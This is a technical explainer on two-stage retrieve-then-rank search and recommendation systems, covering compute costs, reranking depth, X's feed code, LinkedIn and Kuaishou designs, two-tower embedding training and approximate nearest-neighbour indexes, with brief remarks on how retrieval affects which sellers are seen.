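# Retrieve-then-rank search and recommendation systems, and where fairness constraints can be applied in them

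## The parts of a retrieve-then-rank system

A retrieve-then-rank system is a search engine or recommender that chooses its results in two steps. A fast method first cuts a very large collection down to a few hundred items. A slower, more accurate model then ranks them, and the user gets the top of the list. Large web search engines, video sites, social media feeds, shops and job boards mostly work this way, whether the user types a query or opens an app. They use two steps because the more accurate model takes too much computation to run on millions of items for every visitor.

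### One request, from pool to page

The pool is the set of all items a system could show, and N is its size. For an online shop with 1,000,000 listings, N is 1,000,000. The request is the information the system has when it chooses what to show. If a buyer searches the shop for green linen curtains, the request includes those words and perhaps the buyer's language, location and past purchases. A feed usually has no search box, so the request is a particular user at a particular moment.

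Say that 100 listings are relevant to this request, meaning that a buyer who wanted green linen curtains would accept them as proper answers. Real shops have no such clean list. They guess at relevance from clicks and purchases, search companies also pay people to grade results, and all of these signals are noisy. The example simply takes the right answers as known:

| | Large sellers | Small sellers | All |
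|---|---|---|---|
| Listings in the pool | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Listings relevant to the request | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Small sellers offer a fifth of the items in the pool but two fifths of the items this buyer is looking for. The definitions of exposure (the attention an item can expect from its place in the list) and merit (the quality that earns that attention) determine which share the results should reflect.

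The retrieval stage first selects K items, the candidate set, from the pool using a fast, rough measure of how well each item fits the request. In the shop, K is 500. The ranking stage then scores each candidate with a heavier learned model and sorts the candidates by score. The shop shows the top 10 and never runs the heavier model on the 999,500 listings outside the candidate set.

*Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2025) defines a retrieve-then-rank system formally. D is the pool of items, M₀ is a model that takes little compute to run, and M₁ is a model that takes more. The candidate set R₀ consists of the K items in D with the highest values of M₀. The final list R₁ consists of the items in R₀ with the highest values of M₁, ranked by M₁. R₁ can therefore contain only items from R₀. If K is 500, M₁ can move the item that M₀ ranked 500th to first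 place, but it cannot add the item ranked 501st to the list.

The retrieval stage affects fairness because it determines which sellers a buyer can see. If it drops a small seller's listing, no rule in the ranking stage can bring it back.

### How engineers judge each stage

The two stages have different jobs, so engineers hold them to different standards. The retrieval stage should miss little. The usual measure is recall@K:

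recall@K = (relevant items among the K retrieved) ÷ (all relevant items for the request)

If the shop's 500 candidates include 80 of the 100 relevant listings, recall@500 is 0.80. By comparison, a random draw of 500 from the million listings would have an expected recall of 0.0005, and only about one request in twenty would find a relevant listing. The other 420 candidates are irrelevant, but that hardly matters at this stage because the ranking stage can put them at the bottom.

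Recall means little without its K, because enlarging the candidate set from a given ranking never lowers it, and it is 1 by definition at K = N. A team can therefore raise recall by using more computing time. Recall is hard to measure accurately because this requires knowing about relevant items that the system failed to find. Clicks don't reveal these items, since users can't click on listings they were never shown.

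The ranking stage should order items well, especially in the first few places. A common measure of this is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In its simplest form, a relevant item in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. Dividing the page's total points by the total for the best possible page gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose two versions of the shop's page each hold seven relevant listings out of ten, so their recall is equal. If the seven fill places 1 to 7, nDCG is 0.80. If they fill places 4 to 10, it is 0.53.

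A team can do well on one measure and badly on the other. With 80 relevant candidates to choose from, a good ranking model can fill all ten places with relevant listings, and the buyer may be happy. The 20 relevant listings that retrieval missed had no chance of a sale from that request, but an engineer who checks only the finished page won't see that they are missing.

### Designs that resemble it

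The simplest alternative is to score everything with a single model, which Oosterhuis and colleagues call a monolithic ranking model. The shop would then run the heavy model 1,000,000 times per request instead of 500. No listings are cut before this scoring, so any listing left off the page is excluded based on the best score the shop can compute. A small shop with 800 listings should probably do this and skip retrieval.

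Many large systems instead add stages. A longer cascade for the shop might retrieve 10,000 listings, cut them to 500 with a light learned model (pre-ranking), score those 500 with the main model, and then process the top 50 once more (re-ranking). This last stage may use a model that needs even more compute, or it may apply rules, such as one against showing the same seller five times in a row. Researchers often use "re-ranking" more broadly, for any stage after the first. However many stages there are, each picks only from the output of the one before it, so every added cut is another point where a listing can be permanently excluded.

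Large language models can greatly increase the computation needed in the later stages. They are better at judging which of two documents is more relevant than at grading one document alone, but comparing every ordered pair of K candidates takes K² − K model calls, which is 90 for ten candidates and 249,500 for 500. Oosterhuis and colleagues therefore built a system that is not a strict cascade. It learns which individual scores and pairwise comparisons are worth computing, given each document's place in the first ranking, and then combines them. Its nDCG came close to that of comparing all pairs in the top 1,000, with a fraction of the calls. This improves on the usual cascade, but BM25, a classic keyword-matching formula, still supplies the candidates, and the final ranking only reorders them.

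The retrieval stage also differs from a hard filter such as "in stock". A filter tests each item on its own, so whether a pair of curtains passes does not change when a competitor adds a thousand new listings. Retrieval has a fixed number of places, so a relevant listing can be left out because 500 others scored slightly higher. A seller excluded by the stock filter can restock, but a seller whose listing came 501st may have nothing to fix and usually has no way of learning what happened.

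### Where the design came from

Web search engines ranked results in stages before today's recommenders did. In 2006 Irina Matveeva, Chris Burges and colleagues described nested rankers, in which one model orders the results, the lower part of the list is dropped, and another model reorders the rest, several times over. In 2011 Lidan Wang, Jimmy Lin and Donald Metzler proposed a cascade ranking model trained to account for both the quality of the results and the time needed to produce them.

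The best-known account of a retrieve-then-rank system from industry is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). It describes one model for candidate generation, its name for retrieval, and a separate model for ranking. Covington and his colleagues treated this division as established, calling it the "classic two-stage information retrieval dichotomy". They added deep neural networks at both stages, on one of the largest recommenders in existence.

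The YouTube stages also had different targets. Felipe del Río (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, describes the first as a huge classification problem of predicting which of millions of videos a user will watch at a given moment. This stage outputs a few hundred videos. According to a blog digest also titled *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the ranking model instead predicts expected watch time. Its training data pair clicked videos with the time users spent watching them, and clicks that led to long viewing count for more. A video had to pass both stages, and could do well in one but poorly in the other.

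Later systems often run several retrieval methods side by side. Instagram's Explore page uses four types of sources (Meta, 2023). Some capture the user's most recent activity and others capture long-term interests. Meta can compute lists such as locally popular posts ahead of time, in off-peak hours. Engineers mix the sources with tunable weights, so the candidate set depends partly on settings outside any single retrieval model.

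By 2025 this pattern was so standard that, according to Oosterhuis and colleagues, almost every new ranking model of the past decade ended up in a cascade, and researchers had rarely questioned the arrangement.

### A public example: X's For You feed

X (formerly Twitter) publishes the code of its "For You" feed, a production system, in a GitHub repository named x-algorithm (X, 2026). The documentation for the May 2026 release describes the stages in order.

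When a user opens the feed, the system first fetches their recent activity (likes, replies, reposts) and the list of accounts they follow. Candidates then come mainly from two sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows. Phoenix covers the rest of the network. It turns the user and every post into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the one representing the user's interests. X (2026) said in the notes to its January release that Phoenix searches millions of posts.

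Recent posts from followed accounts reach the ranking model more easily than posts from strangers, because the system retrieves them by simple lookup. A stranger's post generally has to score higher on similarity than a very large number of other posts before the ranking model processes it.

Hard filters come next. They remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The ranking stage then applies a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which X adapted from xAI's Grok-1. For each post the May documentation lists fifteen predictions, including the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, mute its author or report it. The score is a weighted sum:

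score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and shares have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Relevance on X therefore means predicted engagement, with X setting the exchange rate between one kind of engagement and another. The transformer scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a post's score does not depend on its company. Later steps do take company into account. They lower the scores of further posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from outside the user's network. The system then sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list, and runs a final check for deleted posts, spam and violent content. (X's documentation also uses the letter K for the number it keeps after ranking, which is a different number from the K of the retrieval stage.)

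X published a fuller version of the code in August 2026. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, the company's vice president of product, described it as the central code that fetches posts, orders them for a particular user and assembles the feed. Coleman said X released it so that outsiders could audit and criticise it. X also added a tool that lets people who posted at least ten times in the past month download data on how the ranking system treated their posts, which is more than most sellers or job applicants can learn about the systems that rank them.

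*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who traced the August code with the help of AI, gives figures for the stages. The system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are there to replace any posts that fail the final check. The August code makes about sixty predictions, up from fifteen in the May documentation, and a post from a stranger keeps 75% of its score. These figures come from one person's reading of a large codebase and may already be out of date, since Musk announced two further changes in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

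According to the blogger's account, when a user refreshes the feed within three minutes, the system can skip retrieval and reuse up to 750 candidates it has already scored, so a post that was not selected the first time generally stays out. The blogger also describes a deliberate boost for newcomers, in which the system can move one eligible post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place in the feed. The system chooses that post from the candidates, so a newcomer's post that retrieval missed cannot benefit.

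## Why the ranking model is not run on every item

If X ran its ranking model on every recent post, no newcomer's post could drop out at retrieval, because there would be no retrieval. Companies avoid this mainly because of what it would cost. The usual argument has four premises:

1. An accurate ranking model reads the request and the item together, so it can't compute a score until the request arrives.
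2. Scoring one pair of request and item takes a certain amount of computing time, c.
3. The pool contains N items.
4. Users expect results within a fraction of a second, and many of them ask at once.

Ranking the whole pool therefore takes N × c of computing time per request, while ranking a candidate set takes K × c.

### What full ranking would cost

Assume a round value of 1 millisecond for c, and take the shop with 1,000,000 listings and 500 candidates. Suppose that 10,000 requests arrive every second and that the shop wants ranking to finish within a tenth of a second. A worker is a processor that scores one pair at a time.

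| | 500 candidates | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time per request | 0.5 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Workers needed to answer one request in 0.1 seconds | 5 | 10,000 |
| Workers needed for 10,000 requests a second | 5,000 | 10,000,000 |

Ranking every item could meet the deadline if 10,000 workers split up each request, but the volume of traffic would make this very expensive.

Full ranking takes N/K times as much compute as ranking only the candidates, which is 2,000 times here. This ratio does not depend on c, so a faster processor reduces both amounts by the same factor. A shop that could afford ten million workers could instead keep its 500 candidates and run a ranking model 2,000 times as heavy on them, so full ranking would also have to give better results than that heavier model to justify the money. Full ranking is practical for a small pool, since the shop with 800 listings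 would need only eight workers to rank everything at ten requests a second.

The shop could compute scores in advance and store them for common requests that repeat exactly, as many short search queries do. But a request that includes the buyer's location and recent purchases hardly ever repeats, and a feed request depends on what the user did a minute ago.

### Costs measured in production

Published figures from LinkedIn can replace the assumed millisecond. LinkedIn's job search uses a small language model to rank candidate jobs. According to *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025), this ranking system has to be able to score 3.15 million items per second. Borisyuk, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LiNR*, tested LinkedIn's retrieval on an index of about 15.5 million jobs. Ranking all of those jobs for a single search would use the ranking system's full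 capacity for about five seconds. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different years.

With LinkedIn's job-ranking capacity, the shop could serve 6,300 requests a second if it ranked 500 candidates for each, or about three a second if it ranked the whole pool. Ranking the whole pool at 10,000 requests a second would take around 3,200 times that capacity.

Engineers have worked to lower c. The ranking model reads a prompt that contains the search and the job description, and the longest descriptions run to about 2,100 tokens (word fragments). Part of the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. *MixLM* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn shortened the prompt. One language model compresses each job description in advance into a few vectors, sometimes only one, which LinkedIn stores. When a search arrives, a second model reads the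 search text together with the stored vectors, processing the search text once and reusing the result for every candidate.

At comparable quality and within the same time limit, this scored 75.9 times as many items per second as reading full descriptions, and 10 times as many as reading summaries. The first premise is therefore too strong, because a system can do much of the reading in advance, though it still has to run a model on every pair. If the shop used the whole tenfold gain to score more listings, LinkedIn's capacity would cover about 31 full rankings a second instead of three.

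The ranking model does seem to improve results enough to justify the heavy computation it uses on the candidates. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) compares the new system with one built around the company's previous ranking model. In job search, nDCG over the first ten results rose by 7.73%, and the rate of poor matches among them fell by 46.88%. This does not show how LinkedIn's search would perform without a ranking model, since the older system had one too.

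### Scanning the whole pool with stored vectors

Comparing embeddings, as X's Phoenix does, is a much simpler way to score items and avoids the ranking model's heavy computation. The system can compute every item's embedding in advance. It then scores an item by taking the dot product of the request's embedding and the item's, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With embeddings of 256 numbers, that takes 256 multiplications per item. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for this kind of arithmetic.

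Brute-force search has been practical for some time. *Recurrent Binary Embedding for GPU-Enabled Exhaustive Retrieval from Billion-Scale Semantic Vectors* (2018) described a brute-force GPU search designed for billions of vectors. In 2024, Borisyuk and colleagues scanned the 15.5 million jobs in about 5 milliseconds per query and fitted up to 240 million vectors on one GPU. By reducing each number in a vector to a single bit, they also searched a billion LinkedIn members on one GPU in under a tenth of a second.

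When someone searches for people, LinkedIn now scans all of its hundreds of millions of member profiles. Das, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search*, split the profiles into shards of up to 35 million, and a single GPU answered more than 500 queries a second on one shard. That is at least 17.5 billion dot products a second. The shop's heaviest load, 10,000 requests a second over a million listings, would need 10 billion. In theory, one such GPU could score all of those pairs, which would take ten million workers at a millisecond a pair. In practice, filtering and sorting the results for each request would require more GPUs.

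Memory is now a tighter limit than arithmetic. To fit more profiles on each GPU, Das and colleagues stored the vectors as 8-bit numbers, and the rounding alone lost 7% to 11% of the correct top 1,000. They recovered almost all of the lost profiles by taking the top 8,000 and rescoring them with 16-bit vectors kept in the server's ordinary memory. At 400 queries a second, rescoring 20,000 profiles instead of 2,000 raised the 95th-percentile response time from 73 to 159 milliseconds. If the time kept growing at that rate, rescoring a whole shard would take almost three minutes. So even within its retrieval stage, LinkedIn uses a fast, approximate pass followed by a slower, more precise one.

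A full scan also still passes only the top-scoring candidates to the ranking model. It avoids the losses of approximate search, which skips most comparisons to save time, but it can't fix a wrong score. Das and colleagues give the example of a search for a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments. A dot product adds up the evidence, so a founder with a perfect background in the wrong city can outscore someone who meets every condition moderately well. They trained vectors with separate segments for location, job title, company and so on, and rescored candidates using the weakest match among the required segments.

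In a live test from April to June 2026, this change raised the share of relevant profiles in the top ten from 63.7% to 79.0% for open-ended searches. LinkedIn left the ranking models unchanged, so the gain came entirely from sending them better candidates. A language model judged relevance in that test, but a blinded human check on 50 queries also found an improvement, of 6 points. LinkedIn still passes only a few thousand profiles to its ranking models, the last of which is a language model that reads the query and the profile together.

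### Generating items instead of scoring them

Generative recommenders do not have to score items at all. The best-documented example is OneRec, from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. It assigns every video a three-part code, and a neural network generates the codes of videos the user is likely to watch, much as a language model generates words. Kuaishou then looks up the videos with those codes.

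The *OneRec Technical Report* (Kuaishou, 2025) describes a design in which each video's code has three parts, each with 8,192 possible values, and similar videos have similar codes. The network picks the parts in order, each based on the ones before it. The amount of computing depends on how many codes the network generates and hardly at all on how many videos are in the pool. However, there are about 550 billion possible codes, and most match no video. When Kuaishou trained the network further with reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes it generated matched no video, until the team added a reward for valid codes that raised the valid share to 95%.

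Kuaishou receives over 400,000 requests a second at peak and must return results in under half a second. The company reports that OneRec, its single-model system, costs 10.6% as much to run as its older multi-stage pipeline. More than half of the pipeline's serving resources went to storing and moving data, which a single model largely avoids.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec*, reported that an early version raised watch time by 1.6%. The later technical report gives a fuller comparison, here for time spent in Kuaishou's main app and in its lighter version:

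| Version of OneRec, and what Kuaishou compared it with | Main app | Lite app |
|---|---|---|
| Generation alone, against the multi-stage system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| Generation plus selection, against the multi-stage system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| Generation plus selection, against the multi-stage system with caching off | +0.20% | +0.55% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% in this measure as significant, so generation alone only matched the older system. It also lowered likes and follows by 2% to 3%. The gains came from adding a separate reward model that scores the generated videos and keeps the best. The version of OneRec that beat the multi-stage system therefore still ranks a small set of generated candidates.

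Part of OneRec's gain came from fresher results. At busy times, Kuaishou's older system saved computing by showing leftover recommendations from an earlier request, and the trial replaced some of that cached traffic with OneRec. Compared with a version of the old system that never used the cache, OneRec's gain was less than half as large, and likes on the lite app were 1.71% lower.

A creator can still miss out under this design, because a video can't be shown if the network doesn't generate its code. Kuaishou reports gains for new videos and a more balanced distribution of views. It also found that, without extra filters, OneRec gave much more exposure to content farms that recycle other people's clips. Lowering the reward for these videos cut their exposure by 9.59%.

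### Whether a deeper candidate set gives better results

The argument so far depends on the assumption that ranking more items would improve the results if computing were free. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Drowning in Documents* with six second-stage ranking models, or rerankers. Five were cross-encoders, which read the query and one document together and output a score, or similar models according to their makers.

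Jacob and colleagues tested rerankers on eight collections, five academic and three from business settings, with at most 10,000 documents each. BM25 and two commercial embedding models supplied the candidates. The rerankers reordered the top K candidates for values of K up to 5,000, and in a separate test they scored every document. The researchers measured recall@10 on the final order.

With fewer than 100 candidates, reranking usually helped. With more, recall fell sharply, often below that of the embedding model alone. When every model ranked the entire collection, the embedding models often beat the rerankers. Some errors were bizarre. For a query about a medical syndrome in Gabonese children, one reranker preferred a text about a combined sink and dishwashing apparatus to a study of Gabonese children with malaria.

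Even an accurate ranking model can fill the first page with irrelevant listings if it is run on every item. Suppose the shop's ranking model wrongly gives one irrelevant listing in 10,000 a score high enough for the first page. Among the 420 irrelevant candidates from retrieval, the expected number of such mistakes is 0.04. Among the 999,900 irrelevant listings in the whole pool it is 100, enough to fill the page ten times over. Retrieval reduces these mistakes because an irrelevant listing reaches the page only if both models are wrong about it.

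Jacob and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. Rerankers take more computing to train, so they are trained on fewer irrelevant examples. In one case they cite, the developers trained an embedding model with 16,384 random irrelevant documents per batch and the matching reranker with four. If Jacob and colleagues are right, better training could remove the decline. Some of their results support this explanation. On the business collections, reranking BM25's results kept improving as K grew, though BM25 was such a weak starting point there that a few candidates from an embedding model would have been better. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model that compared documents in groups of 20, also held up better than the cross-encoders at depths of up to 1,000.

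In their July 2025 abstract, Jacob and colleagues make a slightly milder claim than in the original, saying that effectiveness "gradually declines" and can fall below the starting point. Work from 2026 mostly agrees that returns diminish, but the losses are small. *RidgeRank* (2026) tested rerankers of visual documents at depths from 5 to 100. The best one scored 65.2 at depth 5, 71.1 at depth 20 and 70.5 at depth 100, against 60.9 for retrieval alone. When MongoDB tested its own rerankers, quality rose up to 50 documents and slipped slightly by 200. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) compared depths of 50 and 100. The greater depth roughly doubled the computation but brought only eight more known relevant pairs into reach, and the changes in quality were too small to distinguish from zero.

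The best depth also varies from one query to the next. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, took 1,000 queries over a collection of 8.8 million web passages and had a language model grade the results. For each query they defined the optimal depth as the smallest number of candidates that gives the best possible top ten:

d*(q) = min{k : μ(k) = maxⱼ μ(j)}

μ(k) is the quality of the top ten after reranking k candidates, measured by discounted gain without dividing by the ideal score. Results for some queries kept improving up to the maximum depth, some levelled off early, and some became worse than before reranking. With a strong retrieval model, the optimal depth averaged about 20. Choosing the ideal depth for each query improved quality by more than 7% over always reranking 1,000 candidates, with a fifth of the work.

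That 7% is a ceiling, because reaching it requires knowing the answers before choosing the depth. Eleven standard methods for predicting a query's difficulty did poorly at choosing the depth, and the best of them still needed an average depth of 511 to match the quality of reranking 1,000. A predictor that had a language model grade the first retrieved results reduced this to 331, but that figure leaves out the computing needed for the grading. A single fixed K is too deep for many requests and too shallow for others, and engineers can't yet reliably predict which requests need more depth.

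Results may differ with stronger ranking models. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) used a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hard questions. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raised nDCG over the top ten from 33 to 40, with gains at every step, while the cost grew in proportion to depth. Because the tests stopped at 100 candidates, they don't contradict the 2024 finding that ranking an entire collection makes results worse. None of the 2026 tests went deeper than 1,000, so the evidence for that finding still comes mainly from the 2024 experiment.

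### Impossible, uneconomic or unhelpful

People give three reasons for not running the ranking model on every item: no amount of hardware could finish in time, the same computing would improve results more if used elsewhere, or the results would be no better even with unlimited computing. Which of these reasons hold depends on the model.

| Scoring model | Impossible? | Uneconomic? | Unhelpful? |
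|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of stored vectors | No | No, with enough GPU memory | No, but the score is too rough to order the final page well |
| Model that reads the request and one item together | No, since processors can share the work | Yes for large pools, no for small ones | Often, for the models tested in 2024 |
| Language model that compares groups of items in sequence | Yes for large pools | Yes | Unknown beyond about 1,000 candidates |
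| Generative recommender | Does not apply, since it doesn't score the pool | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The word "impossible" fits only the language model in the third row. Jacob and colleagues had it start at the bottom of the list and work upwards, carrying the best documents from each group of 20 into the next. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra processors would not shorten the process. A million listings would take about 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours at a tenth of a second each. A different procedure that compared groups in parallel would avoid the wait but would still need a lot of computation.

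For models that score one item at a time, cheaper hardware weakens the economic reason for not ranking every item, and better training weakens the claim that full ranking doesn't help. Either could happen without the other. At present the economic reason is the stronger one for any large pool. If the shop doubled K, the size of its candidate set, to 1,000, the seller whose listing came 501st would reach the ranking stage, but the shop would need 5,000 more workers at the assumed millisecond per pair. Ranking every item would take nearly ten million more.

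## How candidates are retrieved

The shop's retrieval stage can find its 500 candidates by matching words or by comparing embeddings, and many systems do both and merge the results.

### Matching words

A word-based system prepares an inverted index, a table that maps each word to the listings that contain it. When a buyer searches for green linen curtains, the system looks up the three words. If 60,000 listings contain "green", 8,000 contain "linen" and 12,000 contain "curtains", it needs to score at most 80,000 listings.

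BM25, the usual scoring formula, adds up one term for each word of the request:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word w occurs in the listing, L is the listing's length and L̄ is the average length. IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, so "linen" counts for more than "green". The constants k₁ and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, in a listing of average length, a word contributes 1 × IDF if it occurs once and 1.38 × IDF if it occurs twice. The contribution never exceeds 2.2 × IDF, so a seller gains little by writing "linen" thirty times.

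BM25 needs no training and is good at matching exact terms such as model numbers. But a listing titled "sage flax drapes" shares no word with the request, so it scores zero however well it suits the buyer.

### Two networks and one inner product

Embeddings can match the drapes to the request because they stand for meaning rather than spelling. The standard design is the two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks. The item tower reads what the shop knows about a listing, such as its title, description and price, and outputs a vector of, say, 256 numbers. The request tower reads the search text and perhaps the buyer's location and past purchases, and outputs a vector of the same length. The score is the inner product (dot product) of the two:

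s(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

where u(x) is the vector for request x and v(y) is the vector for listing y.

Since v(y) does not depend on the request, the shop can compute it in advance for every listing and run only the request tower when a buyer searches.

The drawback is that neither tower has access to the other's input. The item tower has to summarise a listing before the query is known, so the same vector must serve a buyer who cares about the fabric and one who cares about the length.

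An item tower that reads a listing's content can also produce a vector for a new listing before anyone has clicked on it. This is useful because a few items usually get most of the clicks, which leaves little data to learn from for the rest. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations* (Yi, Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes two-tower models designed with this lack of data in mind.

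### Training with sampled negatives

The training data are pairs of a request x and a listing y that the buyer chose. Training adjusts both towers to raise the probability that the model gives to the chosen listing:

P(y | x) = e^s(x,y) ÷ Σⱼ e^s(x,j)

The sum runs over the whole pool, so calculating it exactly would require up-to-date vectors for a million listings at every training step. Engineers therefore estimate it from a sample. Using the training batch as the sample adds the least computation, almost none, because the model has already computed the batch's vectors. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each request has its own chosen listing, and the 999 listings that other buyers chose serve as wrong answers, or negatives.

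However, a listing gets into a batch only when someone has chosen it, so popular listings appear far more often. If qⱼ is the probability that listing j fills any given place in the batch, the batch estimates Σⱼ qⱼe^s(x,j) instead of the unweighted sum in the formula. In batches of 1,000, a bestseller with 1% of all clicks appears about ten times per batch, nearly always as a wrong answer to someone else's request, while a niche listing with 0.01% of clicks appears about once every ten batches. Training therefore pushes the bestseller's scores down about a hundred times as often.

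Yi, Yang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting log qⱼ from each listing's score during training. Because e^(s − log q) equals e^s ÷ q, the subtraction divides each term by the listing's chance of being in the sample, which cancels the bias in the sum. The shop has to estimate q, for instance from how often each listing appears in the training data. When the system answers real requests, it uses s without the subtraction.

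Without the correction, a model with enough data learns to score a listing by log(P(y | x) ÷ q), up to a constant. That measures how much more popular the listing is for this request than it is in general, which is a different thing from how likely this buyer is to want it. The table compares two listings for the same request:

| | Bestselling curtains | Niche curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with this request who choose it | 2% | 0.1% |
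| Share of all training clicks (q) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Score learned without the correction | log 2 = 0.69 | log 10 = 2.30 |
| Score learned with the correction | log 0.02 = −3.91 | log 0.001 = −6.91 |

The uncorrected model ranks the niche curtains above the bestseller, although buyers with this request choose the bestseller twenty times as often. If enough niche listings rank above the bestseller, it can drop out of the candidate set. The correction raises popular listings relative to rare ones, so it may lower a small seller's ranking.

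The standard correction leaves some bias, according to *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025). The usual formula divides the chosen listing's term in the sum by q, as if the listing were in the batch by chance like the negatives, when it is always there. For a niche listing with q = 0.0001, that makes the term 10,000 times too large. A refined formula that treats the chosen listing separately gave better results on public and company data.

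### Finding the closest vectors

LinkedIn scans every stored vector. Companies that can't do this use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors with far fewer comparisons. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Faiss library*, a paper on Meta's open-source search software, that exact methods meant to skip comparisons are no faster than comparing everything when vectors have many dimensions.

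Many of these methods find the items with the smallest distance to the query, whereas retrieval with a two-tower model requires those with the largest inner product. The two rankings are the same if all vectors have the same length. Otherwise, appending one suitably chosen coordinate to each item vector makes them the same.

The simplest approximate index partitions the vectors into lists:

1. Before any request arrives, a clustering algorithm places 1,000 centre points, or centroids, among the 1,000,000 listing vectors.
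2. Each listing joins the list of its nearest centroid, which gives an average of 1,000 listings per list.
3. When a request arrives, the system compares its vector with the 1,000 centroids and picks the 10 closest.
4. The system compares the request with every listing in those 10 lists and keeps the best 500.

That takes about 10,000 comparisons with listings and 1,000 with centroids, roughly a ninetieth of a full scan. Lists are rarely equal in size, so the actual number varies between requests.

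This search can miss a true neighbour. Suppose that each vector is a single number, the request is at 0, and the system searches only the lists of the ten nearest centroids. Those ten all lie to the left of the request, at −1.00, −1.05 and so on down to −1.45, and the eleventh lies to the right, at 1.50. A listing at 0.30 is 1.30 from the closest centroid on the left and 1.20 from the one on the right, so it belongs to the eleventh list, which the system does not search. The system therefore misses a listing only 0.30 from the request, and it may return one at −0.90, three times as far away.

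Searching eleven lists would find this listing and add about 1,000 comparisons, but for other requests the search would still miss neighbours in the twelfth list or the twentieth. Vectors with hundreds of dimensions can fall near many more borders between lists. If one group's listings fall near borders more often than another's, the choice of index affects whose listings users see.

The other common index is a graph. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, introduced the version most people now use, the hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW. Each vector is a point linked to some of its neighbours. The points are arranged in layers, and the bottom layer contains all of them. A random draw decides how high each point reaches, and with a typical setting of 16 links per point, about one point in 16 reaches the next layer up. A million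 listings would give about 62,500 points in the second layer, 3,900 in the third and 240 in the fourth. Links span much longer distances in the sparse upper layers than at the bottom.

A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer. The system measures the distance from the request to each of that point's neighbours, moves to the closest, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current point. It then drops one layer and searches again from the point it reached, continuing down to the bottom layer.

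Always moving to the closest neighbour can end at a point whose neighbours are all farther from the request, even though a closer point exists elsewhere. At the bottom, the system therefore keeps a list of the closest points found so far, up to a maximum size called ef. It repeatedly takes the closest point on the list whose neighbours it hasn't checked, and adds any of those neighbours that rank among the ef closest points found so far. It stops when it has checked the neighbours of every point on the list. The results come from this list, so ef must be at least 500 if the shop wants 500 candidates. With a larger ef, the search finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes longer.

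HNSW can still miss a listing if no path of links leads to it from the part of the graph that the search explores. This is a particular risk when vectors form tight clusters, because if every point links only to its closest neighbours, all the links can stay inside the cluster. Malkov and Yashunin found that searches then got stuck at cluster boundaries. They therefore link a new point to a candidate only if the candidate is closer to the new point than to any of the new point's existing neighbours. This spreads the links in different directions, and some of them lead out of the cluster.

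HNSW is fast, but its links take about 60 to 450 bytes of memory per vector on top of the vector itself. In a test on 200 million image vectors, the HNSW index used 64 GB, while two compressed partition-based indexes built with Faiss used 30 GB and 23.5 GB. The HNSW index took 5.6 hours or less to build, and the Faiss indexes took 11 or 12 hours.

Engineers usually judge an index by the share of the true nearest vectors that it returns. This share is also called recall, but it differs from the recall@K defined earlier, which counts relevant items. Suppose an exact search would put 80 of the shop's 100 relevant listings among its 500 candidates, and the index returns 95% of those candidates. If the index misses relevant and irrelevant listings at the same rate, about 76 relevant listings remain. A better index could recover the four it missed, but only better embeddings could recover the other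 20.

### What a single vector can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many different answers embeddings of a given size can produce. Take n documents and suppose that every possible group of k of them has to be the top k for some request. All vectors have length 1 and contain d numbers, and each member of the group must outscore every non-member by at least 2γ. Weller and colleagues proved that this requires

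d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of groups of k that n documents can form.

The proof bounds how many request vectors fit in the space. Any two different groups each contain a document that the other lacks, so the required score gap puts their request vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the request vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing the volumes gives the limit.

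With a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 12 numbers per vector for groups of two, 52 for groups of ten and 425 for groups of 100. The request has 100 relevant listings, so the shop's 256-number vectors look too small.

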